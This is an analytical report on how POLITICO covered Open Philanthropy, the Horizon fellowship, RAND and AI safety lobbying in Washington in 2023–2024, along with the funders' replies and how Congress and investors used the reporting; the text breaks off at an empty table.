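# How POLITICO's Reporting on AI Safety Money in Washington Was Received

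## What POLITICO reported about AI safety money in Washington, 2023–2024

Between September 2023 and May 2024, POLITICO published a series of stories about who pays for AI policy work in government. Brendan Bordelon, who covers the tech industry's lobbying in Washington, wrote most of them. Open Philanthropy and the Horizon Institute for Public Service appear repeatedly in the stories. Open Philanthropy, called Coefficient Giving since November 2025, is the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, finance. Horizon, a nonprofit that started in 2022 with Open Philanthropy money, places technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks.

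Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. EA's early causes included mosquito nets to prevent malaria. Part of the movement later gave priority to existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and saw advanced AI as a likely source of it. Some people who hold that view want the government to require a license to develop or release the most capable models.

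Many researchers who study the AI systems already in use think this gets the priorities wrong. They worry about bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and regard extinction as speculation. Congress in 2023 had few staff who understood the technology, and each camp feared that the other would reach them first, although a legislature can in principle deal with both sets of concerns.

### London in September, Washington in October

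Laurie Clarke opened the series on 14 September 2023 with "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". ("Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who think advanced AI may well cause human extinction.) Sunak, then British prime minister, was soon to host a summit on AI safety, and Clarke linked his turn toward the subject to Silicon Valley and effective altruism. The UK government had announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce leading its safety research (*Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*). In October, Byline Times (2023) complained that the taskforce included adherents of effective altruism.

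On 13 October, Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. He reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was promoting a licensing plan with Senator Josh Hawley. Bordelon also reported that other current or former fellows worked at the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and at think tanks including RAND and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

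Congress had been the smallest part of the programme at the start. Open Philanthropy's list of the first class has fifteen fellows: ten in think tanks, three in federal agencies and two in Congress. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. On paper, their backgrounds varied. Heinrich's fellow came from the chipmaker Nvidia, and another had organised for Data for Black Lives, one of the groups that Bordelon described as building a rival network focused on present harms.

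### The law on fellows with outside pay

Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) allows nonprofits such as Horizon to pay people who work "on Capitol Hill or in the federal government". This is clearly correct for the federal government, but less clearly so for Capitol Hill.

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), a federal agency can borrow someone from a state or local government, a university or certain nonprofits, and the home employer may keep paying their salary. The assignment can last up to two years, and the head of the agency can extend it by two more. A nonprofit can qualify if one of its main functions is to offer advice, research, education or similar services to governments, or to universities concerned with public management.

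The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) accounts for fellows at the Pentagon better than for fellows in the Senate because of how the law defines a federal agency. Title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Government Organization and Employees*, lists executive agencies, military departments and courts. It also lists the Library of Congress, the Congressional Budget Office, the Architect of the Capitol and a few other legislative branch bodies, but not members' offices or committees. The Office of Personnel Management may add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, so the text does not entirely rule out Senate offices, but a senator's personal staff is still an odd fit for the word "agency".

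The House and Senate each have their own rules for such fellows, which Bordelon did not mention. Guidance from the Senate Ethics Committee (2021) permits fellowships that mainly serve the fellow's education. The Senate's standing rules, in the *United States Senate Manual*, require a supervisor to report who pays the fellow and how much. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the Senate also keeps fellows from working on any issue in which "the individual company or industry" that pays for them has a stake. The House Ethics Manual, which POGO also quotes, prohibits duties that directly or indirectly benefit the sponsor, but the House does not require anyone to disclose the fellow's pay.

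### The grants and the ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

Salaries were a small part of the money. These are the main grants that Bordelon listed in October:

| Recipient | Sum | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort of Horizon fellows | nearly $3 million | 2022 |
| RAND, for work on AI | $5.5 million | April 2023 |
| RAND, for biosecurity | $10 million | May 2023 |
| CSET | $55 million | before its 2019 launch |
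| CSET | $42 million | 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million | late 2022 |

These sums total about $121 million, and CSET received four-fifths of the money, all before ChatGPT appeared. The Center for AI Safety organised the May 2023 letter that warned of a "risk of extinction from AI".

The RAND entries need some correction. Bordelon described the $5.5 million as money to research "potential risks from advanced AI", which is the name of an Open Philanthropy grantmaking area. According to the foundation's grant page, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, put the gift toward a technology policy training programme and a research fund on emerging technology and security. For biosecurity, Open Philanthropy lists $14 million and POLITICO reported $10 million; the reason for the difference is unclear. A separate gift of $10.5 million, listed in Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging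 Technology Initiatives*, dates from October 2023, the month of the story.

Bordelon then traced links to two leading AI companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016. A year later Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant. Asana and OpenAI shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.

The ties to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz took part in the company's $124 million investment round in 2021, and he told POLITICO that any returns would go to his philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Matheny had just joined the company's Long-Term Benefit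 Trust. These ties are matters of record, but what they prove about motive is a separate question.

### Conflict of interest, disclosure and attention

The ethics complaint came from Tim Stretton, who directed POGO's work on congressional oversight. He called Horizon's placements a conflict of interest. He argued that fellows should avoid issues in which their funder has a policy interest, and should not draft bills or brief members where their backers could gain.

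Bordelon cited a page on Open Philanthropy's site that listed "drafting legislation" among the fellows' tasks, and photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI that showed at least two fellows in the room. He had no example of a fellow changing a bill to favor OpenAI or Anthropic. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing. Young's said its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and an aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had mostly handled the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

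Stretton also spoke of the AI industry inserting its own staff into Congress. That description matters because the Senate's limit plausibly applies to Horizon's fellows if Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic makes his foundation, Open Philanthropy, part of the industry, but it is much less clear that the limit applies if the foundation is a charity with strong opinions.

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, objected to paying fellows through Horizon because it seemed to him like an attempt to mask where they came from. He compared it to AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, using an arm's-length foundation to put foreign policy experts in congressional offices.

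The evidence here is mixed. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from Open Philanthropy, and the foundation would not give an updated total. In a recruitment document from August 2022, Horizon sought candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks", language that was gone from its later page. But Horizon also promised "ideological diversity" in the same document, and Bordelon found many of the placements on its public website. Skaggs's worry makes most sense when applied to the source of Horizon's own money. A Senate form that names Horizon would presumably satisfy the disclosure rule, but its reader would learn nothing about Moskovitz. Skaggs inferred that someone designed it this way, and Bordelon printed no document to support that inference. Even so, within days Lazzaro (2023) made the claim more strongly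 in a Fortune newsletter, describing Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence", though Bordelon had not used the word "covertly".

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, were more concerned about the resulting policy. They said talk of extinction would distract Congress from harms already happening and lead to licensing, which only the richest companies could cope with. The licensing objection reflects a fear of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they are meant to restrain.

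The best-documented part of the story is that grantees pushed for licensing. On 19 April 2023, Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic group. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the draft was not yet final. Matheny argued publicly for licensing, as did Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, another grantee.

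The claim that licences would have favoured OpenAI and Anthropic is a forecast, and Open Philanthropy's spokesperson made the opposite one. The two companies also disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had opposed it in June because it "looks like picking winners". The claim that one set of risks was drawing attention away from the other rests almost wholly on quoted opinion. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress would take up AI once and then move on, which may well have been right, but Bordelon gave no count of hearings or bills to show that this displacement was happening.

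Venkatasubramanian also said that Open Philanthropy was running "the same playbook" as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In March 2022, POLITICO's Alex Thompson had reported that Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office. Winters (2022) recounts in *Playing Both Sides* that one of them later became the office's chief of staff, and that the office's lawyers urged another official to withdraw from a Schmidt fellowship. Thompson followed up in December 2022 with "Ex-Google boss helps fund dozens of jobs in Biden's administration".

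### December 2023

*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023), published on 3 December, covered corporate funding of congressional AI fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has sent scientists to Congress for fifty years, had assembled six AI fellows in about two months. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied roughly 35 percent of the funding, and Horizon contributed $150,000 in leftover funds. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. Two of the six offices, those of Heinrich and Rounds, already had Horizon fellows. The others were the Senate Banking Committee and the offices of Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly.

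AAAS said the companies had no part in choosing or placing anyone. Stretton again called the arrangement a conflict of interest. The Senate's wording fits his complaint more closely here than it did in October, because the sponsors were companies that AI bills would regulate. Several people Bordelon interviewed, including some who disliked the practice, blamed Congress for not paying for its own technical staff.

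POLITICO reported on RAND again in the middle of the month, saying it had played a key part in President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October. The fullest retelling is in a hostile letter from Senator Ted Cruz to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to Cruz, POLITICO found that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, above all for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. A RAND spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) went further than both accounts and described RAND as drafting the final documents.

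RAND had taken more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, but the timing does not show that the money bought the access. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House and might have had that access anyway. On 26 December, Bordelon reported that the House Science Committee had questioned a possible federal research grant to RAND.

"When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington", the last story of the year, portrayed a subculture. It was published on 30 December and also circulated as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. Bordelon wrote that effective altruists were "dominating" the approach of the White House, Congress and think tanks to AI. An anonymous biosecurity researcher called it "an epic infiltration", and Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called EA a cult. The story also covered group houses and polyamory, which are irrelevant to who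 wrote which bill. It now put Open Philanthropy's spending on think tanks and staff placements at "hundreds of millions of dollars", but gave no breakdown that adds up to such a figure.

More than half a dozen sceptical researchers spoke to Bordelon, some anonymously because EA-linked donors funded their work. Such funding ties are a real constraint on this kind of reporting, but anonymity leaves readers unable to judge the sources. Connell's first-hand account of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security was firmer. She said superiors there pressed researchers to treat issues as catastrophic to win Open Philanthropy grants. The centre replied that its work on large-scale biological threats long predated the foundation's money.

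Other details in the piece suggest that the newcomers were not dominant. Representative Ted Lieu was noncommittal when an advocate urged him to restrict open-source models, which developers release for anyone to use. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, had heard that the newcomers "were having trouble getting through".

### Lobbyists on both sides, 2024

In *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* (23 February 2024), Bordelon reported that the Center for AI Policy and the Center for AI Safety had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023. Unlike fellowships and research grants, this was lobbying in the legal sense. Each group spent close to $100,000 in the last quarter of that year. Their backers included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, a fund that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports. The groups' aims were now public. The Center for AI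 Policy wanted to make developers liable for severe harms, require permits for high-risk systems, and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. Critics repeated the October objections about small firms and neglected harms.

A month later, Bordelon's *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024) reported a much larger sum from a different donor. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI research, began 2021 with $2.4 million. That May, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it Shiba Inu coins that it eventually valued at $665.8 million. The institute describes the gift as unconditional and in part an endowment. Most of the money was still unspent at the time of the report. The institute spent $180,000 lobbying Congress over AI safety in 2023, and its spokesperson said that its tax status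 capped lobbying at $1 million a year, so the size of the gift is a better guide to what it could give other groups than to its direct pressure on lawmakers.

In May 2024 Bordelon described the other side, a loose campaign led by IBM and Meta that included Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They presented AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Bordelon reported that the campaign was working. Lieu, who a year earlier had said that AI "freaked" him out, now wanted to know exactly what threat a law would stop. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, had been talking with IBM and its allies for months. Seven months after POLITICO's headline about a network that "took over Washington", Obernolte was calling licences for frontier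 AI "the wrong path" and thought that more of his colleagues were starting to agree.

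## How Open Philanthropy, Horizon and AI safety supporters answered

Bordelon's October 2023 story for POLITICO included most of the official replies from the people and organisations he wrote about. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, gave the fullest later reply in an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). The replies mostly concern who controlled the fellows and why the donors were paying.

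### Who chose the fellows

Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". He said Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to the foundation until they could set up their own legal entity. Zwetsloot gave The Chronicle of Philanthropy the same account, saying that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project because he had never run a nonprofit and had no tax-exempt status, but that he ran it independently and the relationship was "really hands-off".

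Levine's statement fits a little awkwardly with how the foundation recruited. In 2021 Open Philanthropy invited applications in its own name, promised training and introductions to hiring managers, and kept a say in whether a fellow could stay for a second term. Luke Muehlhauser, who held the Anthropic board seat, was the fellowship's programme officer. The "we" on the recruitment page may well have meant Zwetsloot's team, writing under the foundation's name, in which case Levine's statement is literally true. Even then, the foundation's consultants would have been doing the screening, so the foundation was not far removed from it.

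Zwetsloot's claim that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices is better supported. Finalists had to find their own host, and those who failed left the programme. Demand from offices was high. The foundation noted that TechCongress, an older fellowship, had received seven placement offers for each of its fellows in 2020. People with several offers tend to pick influential offices, so Horizon fellows could have ended up working for all three of Schumer's lieutenants on AI without anyone planning it.

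Both organisations also denied screening for beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon contrasted this denial with the August 2022 recruitment document, though that document also told candidates that they need not share "any particular worldview or affiliation". The 2021 application form, which asked candidates how their plans "align with Open Philanthropy's goals" on the societal impacts of technology, is harder to reconcile with the denial. In answers to applicants that summer, the Technology Policy Fellowship team wrote that it especially wanted people who shared Open Philanthropy's long-term outlook on AI and biosecurity. The team described this as a difference from TechCongress and the AAAS fellowships, which Levine and Zwetsloot later cited as precedents.

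An interest in long-term effects does not imply a belief in extinction, and people with only relevant expertise were also eligible. The call for the second class, Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, no longer listed a separate statement of motivation. Zwetsloot's denial, made in the present tense in 2023, may be accurate about Horizon, but the process that selected the first class favoured people who shared the funder's priorities.

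Zwetsloot also said that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals". He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon refuses money from donors who want specific policy outcomes, and that fellows and their hosts set the agenda. As examples of fellows' work, he cited auditing AI tools for equity, technology infrastructure in Africa, and helping to run the government's free COVID home-testing programme. If that is right, Moskovitz was not directing fellows in Senate offices. Tim Stretton of POGO had not alleged that he was, and his conflict-of-interest complaint holds whether or not anyone gives the fellows instructions.

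TechCongress runs its fellowship differently. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon in December that it had stopped taking corporate money and treated applicants who only wanted to work on AI as a "red flag". Horizon deliberately recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology because government lacks them. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, supports this approach on the grounds that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs enter government and that better technical knowledge protects against too much regulation as well as too little. Founders Pledge found that every fellow who had finished the programme had stayed in policy or public service. That is good evidence that Horizon does what it set out to do, but it would not reassure a critic worried about lasting influence.

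### The question Horizon did not answer

Bordelon never learned what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said only that spending on the fellows since the first grant of nearly $3 million was "in flux". Tax filings now show the share for Horizon's first year.

Horizon took in $11,937,990 in 2022, all of it contributions, according to the return reproduced in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Two grants listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* add up to exactly that amount: $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable's dates complicate the match, because it lists the larger grant under 2023 and a $6.5 million gift from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation under 2022, which is too large to fit into that year's revenue alongside the other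 two grants. But another figure Horizon reported supports the match. New charities report how far gifts from their large private donors exceed 2 percent of total support, and Horizon reported $11,599,230, exactly the excess from a single gift of $11,837,990.

So as far as anyone can tell, the share in 2022 was 100 percent. Horizon's managing director signed the return on 12 September 2023, a month before POLITICO published. The sum is about four times the earlier grant that Bordelon reported, which did not go to Horizon as an organisation. Open Philanthropy divided that grant among the fellows, some of their hosts and the costs of running the programme, which then still carried the foundation's name. David Skaggs's suspicion that someone was masking the source therefore makes little sense for the first class, though it makes more sense for the later ones, which Horizon ran under its own name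 with Moskovitz and Tuna's money.

Horizon's funding after 2022 is less clear. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon now had to raise money from many sources. The magazine named two other supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, which gave $25,000 over two years. Horizon's revenue was $4.4 million in 2023 and $13.1 million in 2024. More than four-fifths of the 2024 money came through National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable, which hold accounts for other donors and pass on their gifts. Horizon may have broadened its support, but an outsider cannot tell from these records who the donors were.

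Bordelon also missed that Helen Toner, a CSET researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, was the secretary of Horizon's three-member board in 2022.

### Motives and independence

Levine said the idea that the foundation, its funders or its grantees "are motivated by pecuniary interests is misguided". The $30 million for OpenAI in 2017 had been a grant for safety work and bought no equity, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz, who moved Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025, had already pledged any returns to his philanthropy. He said he had invested for the same reason he gave grants, to address the safety and security of powerful AI.

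The pledge makes personal profit an unlikely motive, but a rise in Anthropic's value would still enlarge the budget that pays for fellows and think tanks. That is a milder conflict of interest, though a senator would probably want to know about it. Some AI safety advocates had the opposite worry about the same ties, that closeness to Anthropic made Open Philanthropy too gentle with AI companies and reluctant to fund campaigns for a pause in development.

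The think tanks responded to the charge that funders dictated their work. Jeffrey Hiday, RAND's spokesperson, said its guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes", and that the $15 million it received that year had not affected its recommendations. He added that RAND had reviewed Jason Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust for conflicts of interest and considered him a "financially disinterested trustee". Tessa Baker of CSET said the centre had "complete and independent discretion" over its research, although Open Philanthropy remained its largest donor. Alexa Whaley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) said it took no institutional positions and accepted money from a broad range of sources.

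Bordelon reported no case of a donor changing a finding, and by December he was making a subtler argument. In an interview with Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, an edition of POLITICO's technology newsletter, he said that Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted grantees to study. He argued that money on this scale is hard to refuse, so think tanks converge on the same subject and sceptics become unwilling to speak on the record. A guarantee of editorial independence doesn't prevent this, because a funder can shape a debate this way without changing any conclusions.

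The organisations did address the choice of subjects. Hiday said that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI, and Baker pointed out that some CSET researchers concentrated on present harms. Levine said that many grantees working on AI policy "don't particularly share our concerns around catastrophic risks", but he didn't name any, and doing so would have been far more persuasive. But Bordelon had obtained audio of a meeting at which RAND employees voiced concern about the organisation's AI work. Their concern deserves more weight than suspicion from outsiders, though it isn't evidence that a report was altered.

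RAND's part in Biden's executive order was also less hidden than later retellings suggest. Ted Cruz wrote in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee that Matheny had "openly admitted" RAND's assistance days before the president signed the order. The Washington Examiner's later critical report, *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, conceded that officials' ties to CSET did not mean CSET's donors were dictating the officials' opinions.

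### Would licences help the big companies?

Deborah Raji had argued that a licensing regime would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine replied that rules for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones, would put costs "specifically" on companies with vast resources and so give smaller developers an advantage. Raji and Levine had different rules and different small firms in mind.

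Suppose a licence costs every firm $10 million in testing, security and legal work. A large company has a training budget of $1 billion and a small one has $20 million. These figures are invented.

| Who needs a licence | Cost to the large firm | Cost to the small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | $10 million, 1% of its budget | $10 million, 50% of its budget |
| Only developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | $10 million, 1% | nothing |
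| The same rule, after the small firm raises $125 million to build such a model | $10 million, 1% | $10 million, 8% |

If every developer needs a licence, Raji is plainly right, because the small firm loses half its budget. If only developers above a threshold need one, Levine is right while the small firm stays below it. Once that firm tries to compete at the frontier, Raji is right again, and waiting for the licence may cost the firm more than the fee. If it has to wait six months while paying its staff $4 million a month, the total rises to $34 million, or 27 percent of its new budget. The large firm may also have to wait, but it has older models to sell in the meantime.

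A threshold therefore protects people who build small systems and burdens challengers to OpenAI and Anthropic. The size of that burden depends on details that the October argument did not cover. Congress could charge a fee in proportion to training costs, which would remove large firms' cost advantage but not their advantage in coping with delays. A threshold set in dollars or computing power might cover more firms as their spending grew. A startup that pays no fee could still lose out if it builds on free models and a licensing rule stops their developers from releasing them.

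Levine's reference to "less-resourced start-ups" building "less dangerous systems" matches the second row of the table. Suresh Venkatasubramanian's warning that limits on "risky" AI would give today's leaders an advantage matches the third. One effective altruist complained at the time that Bordelon had followed Levine's point with a rebuttal that contained no argument. The complaint is a bit unfair, since Raji's reasoning appeared earlier in the story. But nobody in the story gave any figures, and Jeff Alstott's licensing draft, which might have shown where a threshold would fall, was not public.

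### Did POLITICO make advocacy look like a conspiracy?

Many AI safety supporters thought the reporting was unfair. On the effective altruists' online forum, the person who posted the October story said it repeatedly implied that Open Philanthropy was reaching into government in some shadowy way. Others objected that Bordelon held critics of the movement to a lower standard than its defenders. They singled out Venkatasubramanian, who had said "Terminator, blah blah blah" and asked what the basis for such fears was. One of them said that effective altruists had written about that basis at great length, and that a few minutes of searching would have turned it up.

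Not all supporters agreed with the complaint. One commenter in October said it was very reasonable to raise the conflict-of-interest concern, which involved investments, board seats and a marriage. The same person guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that a fair comparison with other companies and foundations courting Congress would show nothing unusually risky about Horizon, and asked to be corrected if wrong. Another said that the foundation's influence on Congress was a fact, and that effective altruists wrote about AI in jargon, mostly for one another, and then wondered why journalists missed what they wrote.

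In January 2024, someone involved in effective altruism since 2011 posted a list of POLITICO's stories so that others could follow how Washington saw the movement. One reader replied that posting such a list without explanation could itself make the movement look coordinated and Illuminati-like. The list's compiler doubted that Bordelon was especially hostile, because the compiler had found his reports on other lobbies just as critical, and expected him to turn to a different Silicon Valley lobby next. Bordelon published two more stories on AI safety groups before his May story on IBM and Meta. A commenter on that story complained that he treated industry lobbying as business as usual and philanthropy as weird and possibly nefarious.

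His language about industry does not support this. In December 2023 Bordelon wrote that the AAAS fellowship was "covered with AI industry fingerprints" and asked whether such programmes were closer to a lobbying campaign than to disinterested expertise. He quoted Stretton comparing them to Bank of America paying staff on the Banking Committee. In May he called the IBM and Meta campaign an "influence web", much like the image he had used for Open Philanthropy. He also had better evidence of that campaign's effect, because he could name lawmakers whose tone had changed after months of meetings. The nearest equivalent in his October reporting was Senator Mitt Romney, who said that testimony by Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott gave that testimony at a Senate hearing, a very ordinary form of advocacy.

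The comparison with Eric Schmidt is less flattering to POLITICO, whose readers saw a bigger claim about Horizon with weaker evidence. Winters recounts that government lawyers had been uneasy in Schmidt's case, while Bordelon had no such warning from officials about Horizon. Yet Alex Thompson's second story on Schmidt ran under a plain headline about an ex-Google boss who "helps fund dozens of jobs", while POLITICO described a dozen or so Horizon fellows as a network that "took over Washington". Different reporters wrote these stories, though, and editors often choose the headlines.

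"Took over" is also hard to reconcile with the sums involved. Horizon spent $5.2 million in 2024. The next year, OpenAI and Anthropic spent a combined $6 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. The comparison is rough, since a fellow working in a Senate office may have more influence than a lobbyist.

POLITICO also reported on effective altruists' group houses and love lives, a kind of attention that no corporate lobby, including IBM's, received. Bordelon seemed to find some of this silly. When Schreckinger asked him whether effective altruists were more likely to be holding secret rites at the full moon or messaging one another about thought experiments, he answered, "Obviously the latter."

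In the same interview, though, Bordelon came closest to what his critics accused him of. He said even sceptics took most effective altruists for "true believers". He then suggested that one of the "easy ways to explain" the money was that the talk of catastrophe was "a deliberate distraction" to keep policymakers away from privacy, bias and copyright. Some people at AI companies may have welcomed such a distraction, but Bordelon cited no document or witness to show that anyone had planned one.

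## How investors and members of Congress used the reporting, 2023–2024

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, posted about POLITICO's story of 30 December 2023 and called "AI safety" an astroturf campaign to protect incumbents. Astroturf is paid lobbying disguised as a popular movement. His firm backs AI startups, so he had a reason to dislike rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

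Andreessen had made much of this case before Bordelon wrote about Open Philanthropy. On a podcast that Fortune (2023) covered in July, he said that "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel", with rules so demanding that an AI business would need "fleets of lawyers". He compared the situation to Prohibition, when earnest reformers wanted a ban on alcohol and bootleggers profited from it. That comparison left much more room for sincere supporters of regulation than the term "astroturf" does.

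The story he shared, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, partly supports him. Bordelon reported that researchers feared the movement's funders were using safety rules to "wall off leading AI firms from competition". Robin Hanson had a more innocent explanation. He said many effective altruists think a few closely watched developers are safer than many, and so are "not that eager to reduce concentration". A licensing law passed for that reason could still help OpenAI. But the money Bordelon traced came mainly from Moskovitz's foundation, not from AI companies, and even Émile Torres, a former effective altruist and a severe critic, said the movement's members "literally believe that they're saving the world". The story also quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist allied with the effective altruists, using the word "astroturfed", but about activists on the other side, who accused the movement of distracting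 Washington from racial bias in AI.

### Two camps with one complaint

Deborah Raji also thought licensing would entrench the biggest companies, but she wanted Congress to do more about AI already in use. In the December story she dismissed a study of chatbots and bioweapons by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, saying the information was "stuff that you can literally Google". Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, said AI was already sorting résumés and choosing which ads people saw. Ted Lieu wondered why tech-funded groups so rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition.

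Raji and Andreessen could therefore oppose the same licensing bill. They would probably disagree about a bill requiring companies to audit hiring software for racial bias, because it would address her complaint but add to the legal costs he objected to. A reader who knew only that both had accused the safety movement of regulatory capture could easily miss that disagreement.

In his December interview with Schreckinger, Bordelon distinguished between two groups. The first was a growing group of "effective accelerationists", who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it. He said a lot of this was coming from Andreessen Horowitz. The second was researchers who expected AI to develop in fits and starts like any other technology, and who were frustrated that their view attracted little money or attention.

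Andreessen's side had plenty of money. The same edition of the newsletter reported that super PACs backed by Andreessen Horowitz had raised $78 million to elect candidates friendly to cryptocurrency. (A super PAC may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates.) Although that money was for crypto rather than AI, the firm clearly had experience paying for influence in Washington.

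### The House Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST, a federal agency, was setting up the US AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. The members complained that findings in AI safety were "often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed even about definitions, according to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023). They asked NIST to award money transparently, hold recipients to normal scientific standards and brief the committee.

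The letter did not mention Open Philanthropy or effective altruism. It mentioned RAND only in a footnote, where the members listed RAND's report on AI and biosecurity as an example of research that had not gone through academic peer review.

On 26 December, in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, Bordelon connected the letter to a planned grant to RAND. Heather Vaughan, a spokesperson for the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, told him that NIST had informed committee staff on 2 November that it intended to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition. NIST did not mention the plan at a public session on 17 November or at a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. Vaughan would not say whether RAND was one of the groups. Two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major tech company, said it was,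 and that committee members and staff were concerned about RAND's ties to Open Philanthropy. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made "no determinations".

The anonymous sources may well have been right, though one of them worked for a company with its own interest in AI rules. But the letter complained about secrecy and weak research, and according to Vaughan, the complaint began with what NIST told the staff. Some members may have read POLITICO's October story, but the letter is better evidence that they had a similar concern of their own than that POLITICO influenced them.

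Bordelon himself blurred this distinction four days later. In the story that Andreessen shared, he wrote that RAND was in the running for a federal grant despite "emerging concerns in Congress about the think tank's ties", although the six members had not put any such concern in writing.

They were not trying to stop the safety institute either. In February 2024, two of them, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, led a request for an additional $10 million to establish it. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, also signed (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

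### How a foundation became "Big Tech"

POLITICO's influence is much easier to see in letters from Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, which cite its stories in footnotes. On 1 July 2024 Cruz wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Commerce Department, the National Science Foundation and the Transportation Department. A press release followed, and on 13 September he wrote to RAND. The description of who was paying for AI staff in government changed at almost every step from POLITICO's first story to the RAND letter.

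| Document | Who was paying, or behind the money |
|---|---|
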